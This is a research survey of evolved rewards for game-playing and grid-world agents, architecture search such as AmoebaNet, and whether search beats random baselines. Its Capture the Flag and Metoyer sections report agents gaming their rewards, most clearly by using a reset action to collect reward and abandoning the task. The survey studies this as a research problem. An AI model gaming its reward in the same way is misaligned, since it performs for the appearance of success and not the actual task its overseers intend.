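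Thirty agents trained in parallel for about 450,000 games each, with teammates and opponents drawn from the population and matched roughly by skill. Each agent had an Elo rating, which is also used in chess to estimate the probability of winning from past results. From time to time the program picked two agents and estimated how a team of copies of one would do against a team of copies of the other. If one was clearly weaker, by a threshold of 70 percent, it copied the stronger agent's weights, reward table and hyperparameters. Each copied value then had a 5 percent chance of mutating, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

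Selecting agents for winning guards against one way of exploiting the inner reward. An agent whose table overvalued tagging might tag opponents all game and never carry a flag home. It would collect plenty of reward but lose matches, and the program would replace it with a copy of a better agent.

The reward tables changed during training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled, and the agents defended their base more often. This progression looks sensible, but some of it may be chance, because a copied agent passes on its whole table, including entries that didn't contribute to its success.

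### Results against people

The researchers held a tournament with 40 people with experience of first-person games, on maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat an all-agent team only when paired with an agent, and then only 5 percent of the time. The Verge, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that the probability of winning across the tournament was 74 percent for all-agent teams, 52 percent for strong human players and 43 percent for average ones.

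Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. After six hours on a single fixed map, the testers were winning consistently because they had learned the agents' favorite routes and could avoid them, and the agents did not adapt. The agents had learned to play well on new maps, and when the map changed every game, the testers won 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent.

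Faster reactions explain part of the agents' advantage. They took 258 milliseconds to respond to a new opponent, against 559 for people, and 80 percent of their tags hit, against 48 percent. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an update on the version published in *Science*, reports on agents trained to see everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 percent of games against these agents, intermediate players won 12 percent, and testers looking for weaknesses won 30 percent.

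### How much the evolved rewards contributed

It is hard to tell from the win rates alone how much the evolved rewards helped, because the agents also trained in a population and had a memory that worked at two speeds. The researchers therefore trained versions without some of these parts. One test was "fetch", Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents below had trained on it, and each team consisted of two copies of the same agent.

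| Training partners | Reward | Two-speed memory | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Quake's points | No | 9 |
| Population | Quake's points | No | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | No | 23 |
| Population | Evolved | Yes | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, and evolving it raised the score from 14 to 23 flags. The two-speed memory added another 14. Fetch measures navigation and cooperation, so the gain may be larger or smaller in real matches, where agents must also stop opponents.

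The comparison also has a fairly weak baseline. Quake's points exist to keep score for human players, and nobody tuned them for training agents. Tuning the 13 numbers by hand might have closed some of the gap. There is no random-search control either, which could draw 30 reward tables, keep each one fixed throughout training, and let population-based training tune everything else. Without that control, the experiment shows that evolved rewards beat one hand-made reward, but it does not separate the benefit of evolving rewards from the benefit of trying several.

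### Searching for drives in a grid world

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) included random search over the same rewards with the same budget, in a much smaller setting. It follows up *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), in which Metoyer gave agents a hand-designed reward for satisfying simulated needs and an action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task. Metoyer then tested whether a reward found by search would avoid this.

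The agents lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The reward tracked four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door (or opening a box). Each need $u_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts an episode at 0.5. It falls when its event happens and may refill over time. The reward at each step is the drop in

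$$V=\sum_{k} w_k u_k^2$$

Each need has a weight $w_k$, an amount of relief per event and a refill rate, for twelve parameters in total. The agents were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward plus the ordinary reward for completing the task.

The reward at each step is the decrease in $V$, so an episode's total is $V$ at the start minus $V$ at the end. With positive weights, no agent can earn more than the starting value of $V$, which was 0.64 in the reward that CMA-ES produced. An agent earned about 0.16 for its first pickup of an episode, 0.24 for its first drop and 0.10 for its first door. It earned nothing for later ones, because those three needs never refilled.

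CMA-ES tried 12 generations of 10 candidate rewards, and random search drew 120 candidates from the same ranges. Metoyer trained an agent on each candidate with three random seeds on each of two tasks that involve picking up a key and opening a door. Fitness was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so rewards that produced fast learning scored well. Metoyer then trained new agents on each method's top three candidates, with ten fresh seeds per task, and chose the best of the three as that method's winner. The experiment took 1,560 training runs in total.

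Metoyer pre-registered the study by posting its protocol to a public code repository on 28 October 2026, before the search began. The protocol fixed the code, the 120 random candidates, the rule for choosing winners and every later test. With so many candidates and tasks, a researcher could otherwise run many comparisons and report only the flattering ones. Metoyer predicted that the CMA-ES winner would beat three other rewards on each of three tasks. Seven of these nine predictions held, but the CMA-ES winner did not beat the random-search winner on the training tasks.

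#### The finalists on fresh seeds

| Method | Search score | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (winner) | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search (winner) | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored above every random-search finalist. On fresh seeds, the order reversed completely. Selecting on only three seeds per task favors lucky scores, which could explain why the CMA-ES finalists fell but not why all three random-search finalists rose. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty, but did not test this.

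Random search may have done well because the problem was easy to search. Metoyer's after-the-fact analysis suggests that four yes-or-no choices mattered most: positive weights on pickups and doors, and no refill for either. About one random candidate in 16 gets all four right, so 120 random candidates should include seven or eight that do.

#### Transfer to a task the search never used

The search did not use the third task, KeyCorridorS3R2. In it, the agent must open a side room to find a key, then unlock a different door. Metoyer trained 20 agents on each reward and counted a run as solved if its final success rate was at least 90 percent.

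| Reward | Average success during training | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward plus a bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward, with events specific to this task | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward beat the first three by wide margins, so it was useful beyond the tasks it was selected on. The hand-designed reward did much better still, but on this task it counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, so it relied on a person knowing what mattered. On one of the training tasks, where the hand-designed reward had to use general events, it scored 0.073 against 0.349 for the CMA-ES reward.

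Metoyer's untested explanation is that the evolved reward was given only for the first door of any kind, so an agent could collect it at the side room and then have no incentive to reach the locked door. Under the hand-designed reward, the agent's need for doors also kept returning, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

CMA-ES did better than random search in the table, but the study ran each search only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The twenty seeds measure the two winning rewards fairly precisely, but they don't show what a second run of either search would have found. Both searches together cost about $22 in rented computing, so it would be cheap to repeat them often enough to compare the methods.

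#### Adding a reset action

In the last test, Metoyer used the CMA-ES reward to train new agents on one of the original tasks, DoorKey-8x8. For half of the agents, an action that normally does nothing set every need to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately earned the full 0.64. The pre-registered rule was to predict a collapse if the action's first use would earn a positive reward.

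With the reset, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no extra reward had averaged 0.286 on this task, so after the reset, agents with the evolved reward did worse than agents without it, though that comparison used different seeds and was not one of the registered tests.

An agent could still press the reset once, open the door, and collect both rewards. The problem was more likely that a press left almost no reward to lead the agent toward the key and the door. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their behavior remained close to random throughout.

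Metoyer concludes that selection can only remove failures that occur in the environments used for selection, and recommends including foreseeable exploits there. The result is strong for this reward on this task, but the search had little chance of finding a safe reward even if the selection environments had included the reset. A first press always earns a quarter of the sum of the weights, regardless of the relief and refill rates. Only a sum of zero or less would remove that incentive, and the useful rewards tended to have positive weights on pickups and doors. A search over a richer set of rewards might do better.

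The two studies also differ in when selection took place. In Capture the Flag, agents were still being selected on wins while their rewards evolved, so a reward table that misled them could still be eliminated. Metoyer froze the reward before adding the reset, so the outer loop could not adjust the reward to account for it.

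## Regularized evolution and the AmoebaNet architectures

An outer loop can also change the network itself while leaving the loss and the reward fixed. Real and colleagues at Google Brain ran an architecture search in which each candidate was the design of an image classifier. The search produced the AmoebaNet family of networks. The work also included one of the few comparisons of evolution with random search and a strong rival method at equal compute, and it introduced an unusual rule for removing candidates.

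### The NASNet search space

Real and colleagues borrowed their search space from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). Good hand-made classifiers tend to repeat a small module many times, so Zoph and colleagues fixed the network's overall plan by hand and searched only for the module, called a cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell shrinks them. The network is a long stack of normal cells with a reduction cell at a few points. All cells of the same type share one design, but each has its own weights.

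A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and performs five pairwise combinations. Each combination takes two values, applies an operation to each, and adds the results. The values can be the cell's two inputs or the results of earlier combinations. Any combination result that no later combination uses goes into the cell's output.

Three of the eight operations are separable convolutions of different sizes, which slide a small grid across the image and need relatively few weights. A fourth is a dilated convolution, whose grid has gaps and so covers a wider area. The others are a 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1 one, average pooling and max pooling, which summarize small patches, and the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Each combination requires choosing two inputs and two operations, so a pair of cells takes 40 choices.

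The NASNet search space contains much of what people already knew about image classifiers. Zoph and colleagues chose its operations from those common in published networks. In *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, Real (2018) contrasts this with an earlier experiment that started from a thousand identical networks with no hidden layers and used simple mutations, such as removing a convolution or changing the learning rate. That search reached a test error of 5.40 percent on CIFAR-10, while evolution in the NASNet space reached 3.34 percent with fewer weights. Training methods and hardware had also improved in between, so the space doesn't account for the whole difference, but excluding badly planned networks gives a search a considerable advantage.

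### One cycle of the algorithm

The population always holds 100 trained architectures, which are random at the start. One cycle might go as follows:

1. The program draws 25 architectures at random from the population.
2. It picks the one with the highest validation accuracy, say 91.8 percent, as the parent.
3. It copies the parent's design and makes one random change. It might replace a max pooling with a 5×5 separable convolution, or connect one input of a combination to a different earlier result.
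4. It trains the child from random weights for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images, and measures its validation accuracy, say 91.2 percent.
5. It adds the child to the population and removes the oldest member, however accurate that member is.

The child joins the population even though it scored lower than its parent. After training 20,000 models, the search returns the most accurate of them, even if that model has since been removed from the population.

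Selection is quite strong. Each member stays in the population for 100 cycles and each cycle produces one child, so the average member has one child. A member that ranked first throughout its stay would have more than 20, one that ranked tenth would have about two, and one that ranked twentieth would usually have none. The chance that a parent comes from the bottom half of the population is less than one in 30 million, because all 25 draws would have to come from that half.

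### Why remove the oldest

The usual form of tournament selection removes the worst member of the sample. Real and colleagues call their version aging evolution. They also call it regularized evolution because they think it keeps the search from fitting noise, as regularization does in ordinary training.

The noise comes from training. Two runs of the same architecture start from different random weights and end with different accuracies, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point in these experiments. If architecture A averages 90 percent over many runs but scores 92 in the search, it ranks above B, which averages 91 and scored 91. In a search of 20,000 models, about 450 should score at least two standard deviations above their own average, as A did.

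If the program removes only the worst model in each sample, A can stay in the population indefinitely. It beats B in every tournament they both enter and keeps producing children whose true accuracy is about 90 percent. With aging, the program removes A after adding 100 more models. A has had many children by then, but each was trained from scratch and most scored around 90 percent, so they tend to lose to B's children. An architecture can therefore persist only through descendants that also score well when trained from scratch.

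Real and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. They tested it on a toy problem with no neural networks, where each candidate is a string of $D$ zeros and ones. A candidate's score is its fraction of zeros plus random noise of standard deviation 0.01, and each search evaluates 10,000 strings. They tuned the population and sample sizes separately for the two removal rules, averaging 100 simulations per setting. Aging was never worse than the other rule; the two did about equally well on short strings, and aging did significantly better on long strings.

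The arithmetic of the toy problem fits the conjecture. Changing one of the $D$ digits changes the true score by $1/D$. With 20 digits that is 0.05, five times the noise, so a single measurement nearly always shows whether a change helped. With 500 digits it is 0.002, a fifth of the noise, and most apparent improvements are partly luck. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the toy problem does not show that the same mechanism operates in architecture search.

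Five small experiments on CPUs also compared the rules on real networks. Three used one dataset each (grayscale CIFAR-10, grayscale ImageNet and MNIST), and the other two used larger search spaces with 19 operations, one of which also allowed 15 combinations per cell. Aging gave significantly higher accuracy in all of them except grayscale ImageNet, where the runs were very short. In the two larger spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it. Aging also did better at full scale, though with only one run per setting.

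*A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), however, found that with a population of 30, removing the worst architecture worked better than removing the oldest, and used that version. The length of the search may explain the conflicting results. Aging discards good architectures along with lucky ones, and its benefit takes generations to build up, so a short search may lose good architectures without gaining much.

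The conjecture also depends on children training from scratch. Underwood, Madhastha and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Patterns of Deep Learning Model Evolution in Network Architecture Search*, studied aging evolution in DeepHyper, a system for running architecture searches on supercomputers. They added an option for a child to start with layers copied from an earlier model, which shortens its training. This should make aging evolution less effective at removing architectures that scored well by luck, since a child can inherit unusually good weights along with the design.

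### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

Zoph and colleagues had searched the space with reinforcement learning. A neural network called the controller assigns probabilities to the options for each choice in the cells. The program draws an architecture from them, trains it, and uses its validation accuracy as the reward, so options that appear in accurate architectures become more likely. This method had produced the best published results on CIFAR-10 when Real and colleagues began their work.

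Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each. Every run trained 20,000 models for 25 epochs each on CIFAR-10, using 450 GPUs for about seven days. The three methods used the same code for building, training and scoring networks. The researchers tuned the learning rate of the reinforcement learning method until accuracy dropped at both higher and lower values, but tried only a few settings for evolution. If anything, the extra tuning favored reinforcement learning, as did the search space, which Zoph and colleagues had designed for it.

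Evolution improved faster at first. Reinforcement learning took roughly twice as long to reach half of the maximum accuracy, though Real and colleagues warn that the ratio depends on how one measures speed. The two methods ended with about the same accuracy, and both were significantly better than random search. The main measure was the average test accuracy of each run's best 100 models, chosen by validation accuracy. Averaging over 100 models reduces the effect of luck, and the researchers kept test accuracy hidden from the algorithms and themselves until they drew the final graphs.

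The smaller experiments gave similar results. In all five settings, evolution was ahead of reinforcement learning after 5,000 models and matched or beat it after 20,000. The early lead is useful when there isn't enough compute for a full search.

The advantage over random search is modest. In earlier experiments by Zoph and colleagues, the best network from reinforcement learning was just over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search with equal compute. They described random search as hard to beat and attributed its good performance to the design of the search space. In some other search spaces, researchers have found almost no advantage.

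A partial check comes from Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, who trained about 423,000 small architectures three times each and published the scores. A search can then look up an accuracy in a second rather than train a network for hours, so repeating it many times is cheap. On this benchmark aging evolution beat reinforcement learning, which in turn beat random search. (Real was one of the researchers who built the benchmark.)

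### AmoebaNet-A and its place in 2018

To get a usable classifier, Real and colleagues took the best designs from the search, stacked more cells, widened the layers, and trained the enlarged networks for much longer. AmoebaNet-A was the enlarged network with the best validation accuracy. Its results on CIFAR-10 compare with earlier networks as follows:

| Network | Designed by | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
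|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | People | 25.6 | 3.46 |
| Earlier evolved network (2017) | Evolution | 5.4 | 5.40 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.41 |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3.2 | 3.34 ± 0.06 |
| AmoebaNet-A, smaller version | Evolution | 2.6 | 3.40 ± 0.08 |

AmoebaNet-A's lead over NASNet-A is only 0.07 points. Zoph and colleagues also reported networks from two of their other searches, with errors of 3.59 and 3.73 percent, so repeating the same kind of search can change the result by several times that amount. The difference in size is more convincing, since the smaller AmoebaNet-A matched NASNet-A with about a fifth fewer weights. Some larger hand-designed networks, trained with additional techniques, had errors as low as 2.31 percent at the time.

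On ImageNet, an AmoebaNet-A with 99.6 million weights classified 82.8 percent of the test images correctly. NASNet-A scored 82.7 percent, as did the best hand-designed network, which had 145.8 million weights. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the lead is about 50 images and could easily be chance. In the published version of the paper, Real and colleagues enlarged AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights and reached 83.9 percent. On that basis they describe it as the first evolved classifier to surpass hand designs. But the enlarged network is more than three times the size of its hand-designed rival, so the comparison does not separate the merits of the design from the effect of size.

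The best ImageNet accuracies have since risen, passing 90 percent in 2021, largely because networks were bigger and had trained on hundreds of millions of additional images. The first networks to pass that mark included an enlarged version of EfficientNet, a network found by search, and a hand-designed transformer. Most large image models since then have been hand-designed, but search has remained common for small networks that must run quickly on phones and similar devices.

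### Unintended selection for fast training

These searches measured fitness by accuracy alone. After enlargement, the evolved networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed far fewer arithmetic operations per image. Real and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that evolution was indirectly selecting for speed. Because the machines run asynchronously, a network that trains quickly can enter the population and have children sooner.

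If each of the 450 GPUs trained one model at a time, 20,000 models in seven days works out to roughly 3.8 hours per model. About 119 models finished each hour, so an architecture spent only about 50 minutes in the population before aging removed it, hours before its children finished training. The number of children it produced in those 50 minutes therefore depended on its accuracy, while how soon they joined the population depended on how fast they trained.

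Let $R$ be the average number of children per member of a family line, and $T$ the time a child takes to train. After a time $t$, one founder has about $R^{t/T}$ descendants in the newest generation. With $R=2$ and $T=4$ hours, that gives 8 descendants after 12 hours. A slightly less accurate line with $R=1.8$ that trains in 3 hours has about 10.5. If $R=1$, training speed makes no difference, because $R^{t/T}$ is 1 for any $T$.

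This agrees with simulations of asynchronous evolution. In *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, Karns and Desell (2025) repeated an earlier study by Scott and De Jong on a problem with two optima, with a million simulated runs per setting. When the optima were equally good but one was faster to evaluate, the search ended at the faster one in 74 percent of runs, against 50 percent when both took the same time. When the faster one was clearly worse, the search still ended there in 64 percent of runs, against 39 percent with equal times. Scott and De Jong had found no bias toward faster candidates when every candidate had the same fitness, which is consistent with the formula for $R=1$.

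The simulated algorithm differs from that of Real and colleagues. It had a population of ten, mixed the genotypes of two parents, and did not use aging, so its percentages don't apply to theirs. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) cites work in which the bias depended on how much evaluation times varied and how many processors were used. Both could matter a lot in a search with 450 machines and a population of 100.

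The evidence from evolving real networks is less clear. Singh, Lyu and Desell (2026), in *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction*, evolved small networks that forecast readings from aircraft engines, a coal plant and wind turbines. They tried two published corrections for the bias. One gives priority to parents that have reproduced least, and the other lets a network become a parent while it is still training. Neither correction on its own significantly reduced forecasting error or produced larger networks.

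Regularly replacing the worst of ten subpopulations with mutated copies of the best network did help. Doing this after every 50 networks increased the average number of connections by 60 to 140 percent, depending on the dataset, and cut the error on the coal data by 23 percent. The researchers think that frequent replacement stops the bias from building up. Networks in this system may also gain connections over generations, in which case repeatedly copying the best one would add connections by fitting more generations into the same budget. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

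A direct test on the NASNet space would be simple but would take a lot of compute. One could delay adding each trained model to the population until a fixed time after its training began, so that every model took equally long to enter, and check whether the evolved networks still needed little compute to run.

### Wide cells and small stand-ins

The evolved cells also had high fan-in, meaning that many results feed into the same point. A cell's output collects every result that no other combination uses, so all five combinations feed it if they sit side by side, but only the last does if they form a chain. A cell with high fan-in at its output is therefore wide and shallow.

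Wide, shallow cells may make good classifiers, but the search may also have selected them because it trained each candidate for only 25 epochs before scoring it. These cells give the gradient short paths, which tends to help a network learn quickly.

The same concern applies to everything the search selected, since the final classifiers were much larger than the candidates. Real and colleagues found that enlarging the networks added noise to their ranking but roughly preserved the order of the three methods, with random search still last. This supports the comparison between methods, but it is weaker evidence that the search found the best individual design, because a design that is mediocre when small and excellent when large would never have been enlarged.

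A bigger proxy did not obviously help. Real and colleagues found AmoebaNet-B by searching the space of 19 operations with larger candidates, each trained for 50 epochs. At 2.8 million weights, its error was 3.37 percent, about the same as AmoebaNet-A's at that size.

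## How much architecture search adds over random search

Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search in the NASNet space, though not by much. From 2019 on, several groups asked how much of the progress credited to architecture search came from the search itself. A searched network can beat an older hand-designed one for other reasons. It may have been trained with more passes over the data and more techniques to prevent overfitting, or nearly every network in its search space may be good.

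One can write the advantage as a sum. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the older network as first published and $A_0'$ its accuracy after retraining with the new recipe. Let $\bar A$ be the average accuracy of architectures drawn at random from the search space, $A_N$ that of the best of $N$ random draws, and $A_s$ that of the searched network. Then

$$A_s-A_0=\underbrace{(A_0'-A_0)}_{\text{recipe}}+\underbrace{(\bar A-A_0')}_{\text{space}}+\underbrace{(A_N-\bar A)}_{\text{random search}}+\underbrace{(A_s-A_N)}_{\text{search method}}$$

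Only the last term is due to the search method, provided the $N$ draws use as much compute as the search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling from random search. Random sampling draws one architecture, so its expected accuracy is $\bar A$. Random search evaluates $N$ architectures and keeps the best, which gives $A_N$. A method can therefore beat random sampling and still lose to random search.

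### Random search with a full budget

The early random baselines were weak. The ENAS paper compared its reinforcement learning search with a single random architecture. The DARTS paper compared its gradient descent search with eight on a text task and 24 on images. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search roughly the compute that DARTS used. Its version trains every random architecture for one epoch, trains the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. With poor candidates stopped early, random search covered over 300 architectures on the text task and over 700 on images.

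The text task was Penn Treebank (PTB), scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Lower is better in every column below.

| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average (%) | CIFAR-10 error, best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29 | not reported |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
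| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 | 2.71 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not reported | 2.89 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 | 2.62 |

Random search with early stopping performed about as well as ENAS on both the image and text tasks, but worse than DARTS. With weight sharing, which takes much less computation to score candidates, random search came close to DARTS on images and beat it on text. The lead on text is fragile, since perplexity was 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated the experiment with new seeds. On images, the average error over six runs was 2.92 percent. The image results probably slightly overstate random search's performance, because Li and Talwalkar tried several settings of the method and describe scoring the random architectures on the CIFAR-10 test set.

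They then checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Exact reproduction requires the search code, the evaluation code, a record of any tuning, and the random seeds. Six papers came with search code and seven with evaluation code, but none came with seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of them exactly. A result can fail this strict test and still hold up. DARTS, for example, had a published image error of 2.76 percent, and the rerun gave 2.78 percent. The ENAS text result did not hold up, because its published architecture reached a perplexity of 58.6 when retrained with the DARTS code, which was worse than published.

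### The recipe and the space

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen with the same recipe. In 13 of the 40 pairs, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. NSGA-Net, the only evolutionary method among the eight, had the best average over the five datasets, a relative gain of about 1 percent over random sampling. It did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which its designers had tuned it.

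Their further experiments on CIFAR-10, mostly in the space that DARTS uses, give a sense of scale.

| What changes | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training recipe, from the plainest to the fullest | over 3 |
| Architecture, from the worst to the best of 214 random draws | 1.38 |
| Largest average gain of any search method over random sampling | 0.69 |
| Set of operations, from the usual one to a deliberately poor one | 0.18 |
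| Random seed, for the same architecture | 0.13 on average, 0.39 at most |

With the fullest training recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15 percent accuracy, only a quarter of a percentage point below the best published result. Yang and colleagues compared each method with random sampling. The gains would have been even smaller if they had used the best of several random draws, which is harder to beat.

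The training recipe also accounts for some of the progress on ImageNet. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, retrained three well-known phone-sized networks under identical conditions. MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, rose from its published accuracy of 72.0 percent to 73.3. MnasNet, found by a search that trained thousands of candidates, stayed at 74.5. Its lead fell from 2.5 points to 1.2, so about half of the published advantage came from better training.

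Human choices about a network's overall structure can matter more than the search within it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Xie and colleagues wired networks with random-graph generators from the study of social networks. Some of these networks reached state-of-the-art accuracy. The experiment was meant as a null model, but more than three quarters of the citing papers that *Pitfalls* counted presented it as evidence that architecture search works.

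### Weight sharing and its rankings

Most of the methods in these comparisons save compute through weight sharing. The program builds one large network that contains every option in the search space, and each candidate is a path through it. For each small batch of images, the program picks a path and updates only the weights along it. It later scores a candidate by running the validation images through that candidate's path with the shared weights, without training the candidate separately. This reduces the compute for a search from thousands of GPU days to about one.

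The scores can be wrong because the candidates share weights. The same convolution has to work after every kind of layer that might precede it, so its weights end up as a compromise. Some weights also train more often than others. For example, Bender and colleagues simulate a narrow layer by switching off the rightmost channels of a wide one, so the leftmost channels train at every step and the rightmost only occasionally.

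Selection depends on order, so the useful check is whether the shared weights rank candidates as separate training would. Kendall's tau measures this. For every pair of candidates, one asks whether the two rankings agree on which is better:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in agreement}-\text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five architectures have the true order A, B, C, D, E, which makes ten pairs. Here are three rankings that shared weights might produce:

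| Ranking from shared weights | Pairs in agreement | Tau | True place of the top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, E, C, B, D | 6 | 0.2 | 1st |
| C, B, A, E, D | 6 | 0.2 | 3rd |
| E, A, B, C, D | 6 | 0.2 | 5th |

All three have the same tau, but a search ends with the best architecture, a middling one, or the worst, depending on which of the three it relies on. When tau is low, luck largely decides the winner.

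In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict accuracy from a description of the architecture, ten times each and compared them with random sampling. They concluded that the methods do no better than random, but in their results ENAS and NAO beat random sampling on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 0.4 points, a statistically significant margin. On text, none of the three methods beat random sampling.

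They then used search spaces small enough that the true ranking of architectures was known. In one, they trained each of 32 text-processing cells ten times. The average tau between the shared-weight and true rankings was −0.004, no better than a random ordering, and in a typical run the shared weights ranked the sixth-best cell first. For image cells they used NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues' published table of accuracies. Tau fell from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven, so the ranking got worse as more architectures shared the same weights.

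To see how much this harmed the search, they let ENAS and NAO learn from the true accuracies in the table instead. If the best architecture a method finds in ten runs ranks $r$th among $M$, ten random draws contain nothing better with probability $(1-r/M)^{10}$. With $M$ = 423,624, this gives the following.

| Method | Best rank, shared weights | Chance of beating ten random draws | Best rank, true accuracies | Chance of beating ten random draws |
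|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 96,939 | 0.07 | 4,610 | 0.90 |
| NAO | 19,552 | 0.62 | 3,543 | 0.92 |
| DARTS | 57,079 | 0.24 | not run | not run |

NAO's 0.62 overstates the benefit of its search, because its final choice always came from the random pool it started with. Each true accuracy used in the right-hand half of the table required a full training run, which weight sharing was meant to avoid. The experiment does isolate the effect of the score, since the same search methods went from poor to good when the ranking they learned from became reliable.

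*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports the same pattern. Its rankings vary from run to run, correlate only weakly with the true ranking, and seldom place a good model first. Part of this variation would remain even without weight sharing. Yang and colleagues fully trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the seed, and tau between the two rankings was 0.48. Accuracies in that space have a standard deviation of just 0.23 points, so a 0.13-point change from the seed is enough to reorder them. This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that searching with 8 cells and then building with 20 disrupts the ranking, because tau between the two depths was 0.54, no lower than tau between the two seeds.

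### The collapse of DARTS

Random errors in ranking architectures mostly waste effort, but errors that favor a particular kind of architecture will lead the search to that kind. DARTS is the clearest case of this bias, although it uses gradient descent rather than a population and mutations.

DARTS replaces each choice between operations with a weighted mixture of all of them. An operation $o$ with adjustable strength $\alpha_o$ has a share of $e^{\alpha_o}/\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}$ in the mixture. Gradient descent adjusts the ordinary weights on the training data and the strengths on the validation data. At the end, the program keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search therefore lowers the validation loss of the mixture, although the goal is an accurate final network.

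When a DARTS search runs for long, the strongest operation is more and more often the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The resulting cells are shallow, have few weights to train, and classify poorly. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports five runs in which test error closely tracked the share of skip connections. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* that DARTS does lower its validation loss, but the architectures perform poorly when that loss curves sharply around the solution. This makes sense because discarding all but one operation moves the network far from the mixture, which raises the loss a lot when the surface is sharply curved.

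Researchers disagree about why the search favors skip connections. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to overfitting. In its CIFAR-100 searches, the mixture reached 99 percent accuracy on the training data and 60 percent on the validation data. The later cells then did best by taking features straight from the earlier ones, and because all cells share one design, the preference spread to the whole network. Other work attributes it to training speed. According to an analysis described in *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a mixture with more skip connections trains faster, so its validation loss falls sooner and the search strengthens them further. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) accordingly adds an auxiliary skip connection during the search, so that the candidate's score no longer reflects how much it eases training. Both accounts may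 be partly right, and in both the skip connection scores well because it helps the mixture.

Liang and colleagues address the problem by stopping the search as soon as a normal cell contains two skip connections. This gave an error of 2.32 percent on CIFAR-10 in under 0.4 GPU days. The method works by optimizing a faulty score less, and the limit of two comes from one set by hand in an earlier method, so some of the credit belongs to human judgment.

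### Where good architectures are rare

Random search may do well in these spaces because researchers had already searched by hand for what works, as they did with the NASNet space. If so, architecture search adds little over random search because of how the space was chosen, and it should add more in a space that nobody has pruned.

Bender and colleagues compared TuNAS, a weight-sharing search that uses reinforcement learning, with random search in three search spaces on ImageNet. They considered only architectures that ran at about the same speed, repeated every search five times, and gave random search two to three times as much compute.

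| Space | Architectures | Random average (%) | Best of 50 random (%) | TuNAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about $10^{21}$ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| The same, with layer widths also open | about $10^{28}$ | 72.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
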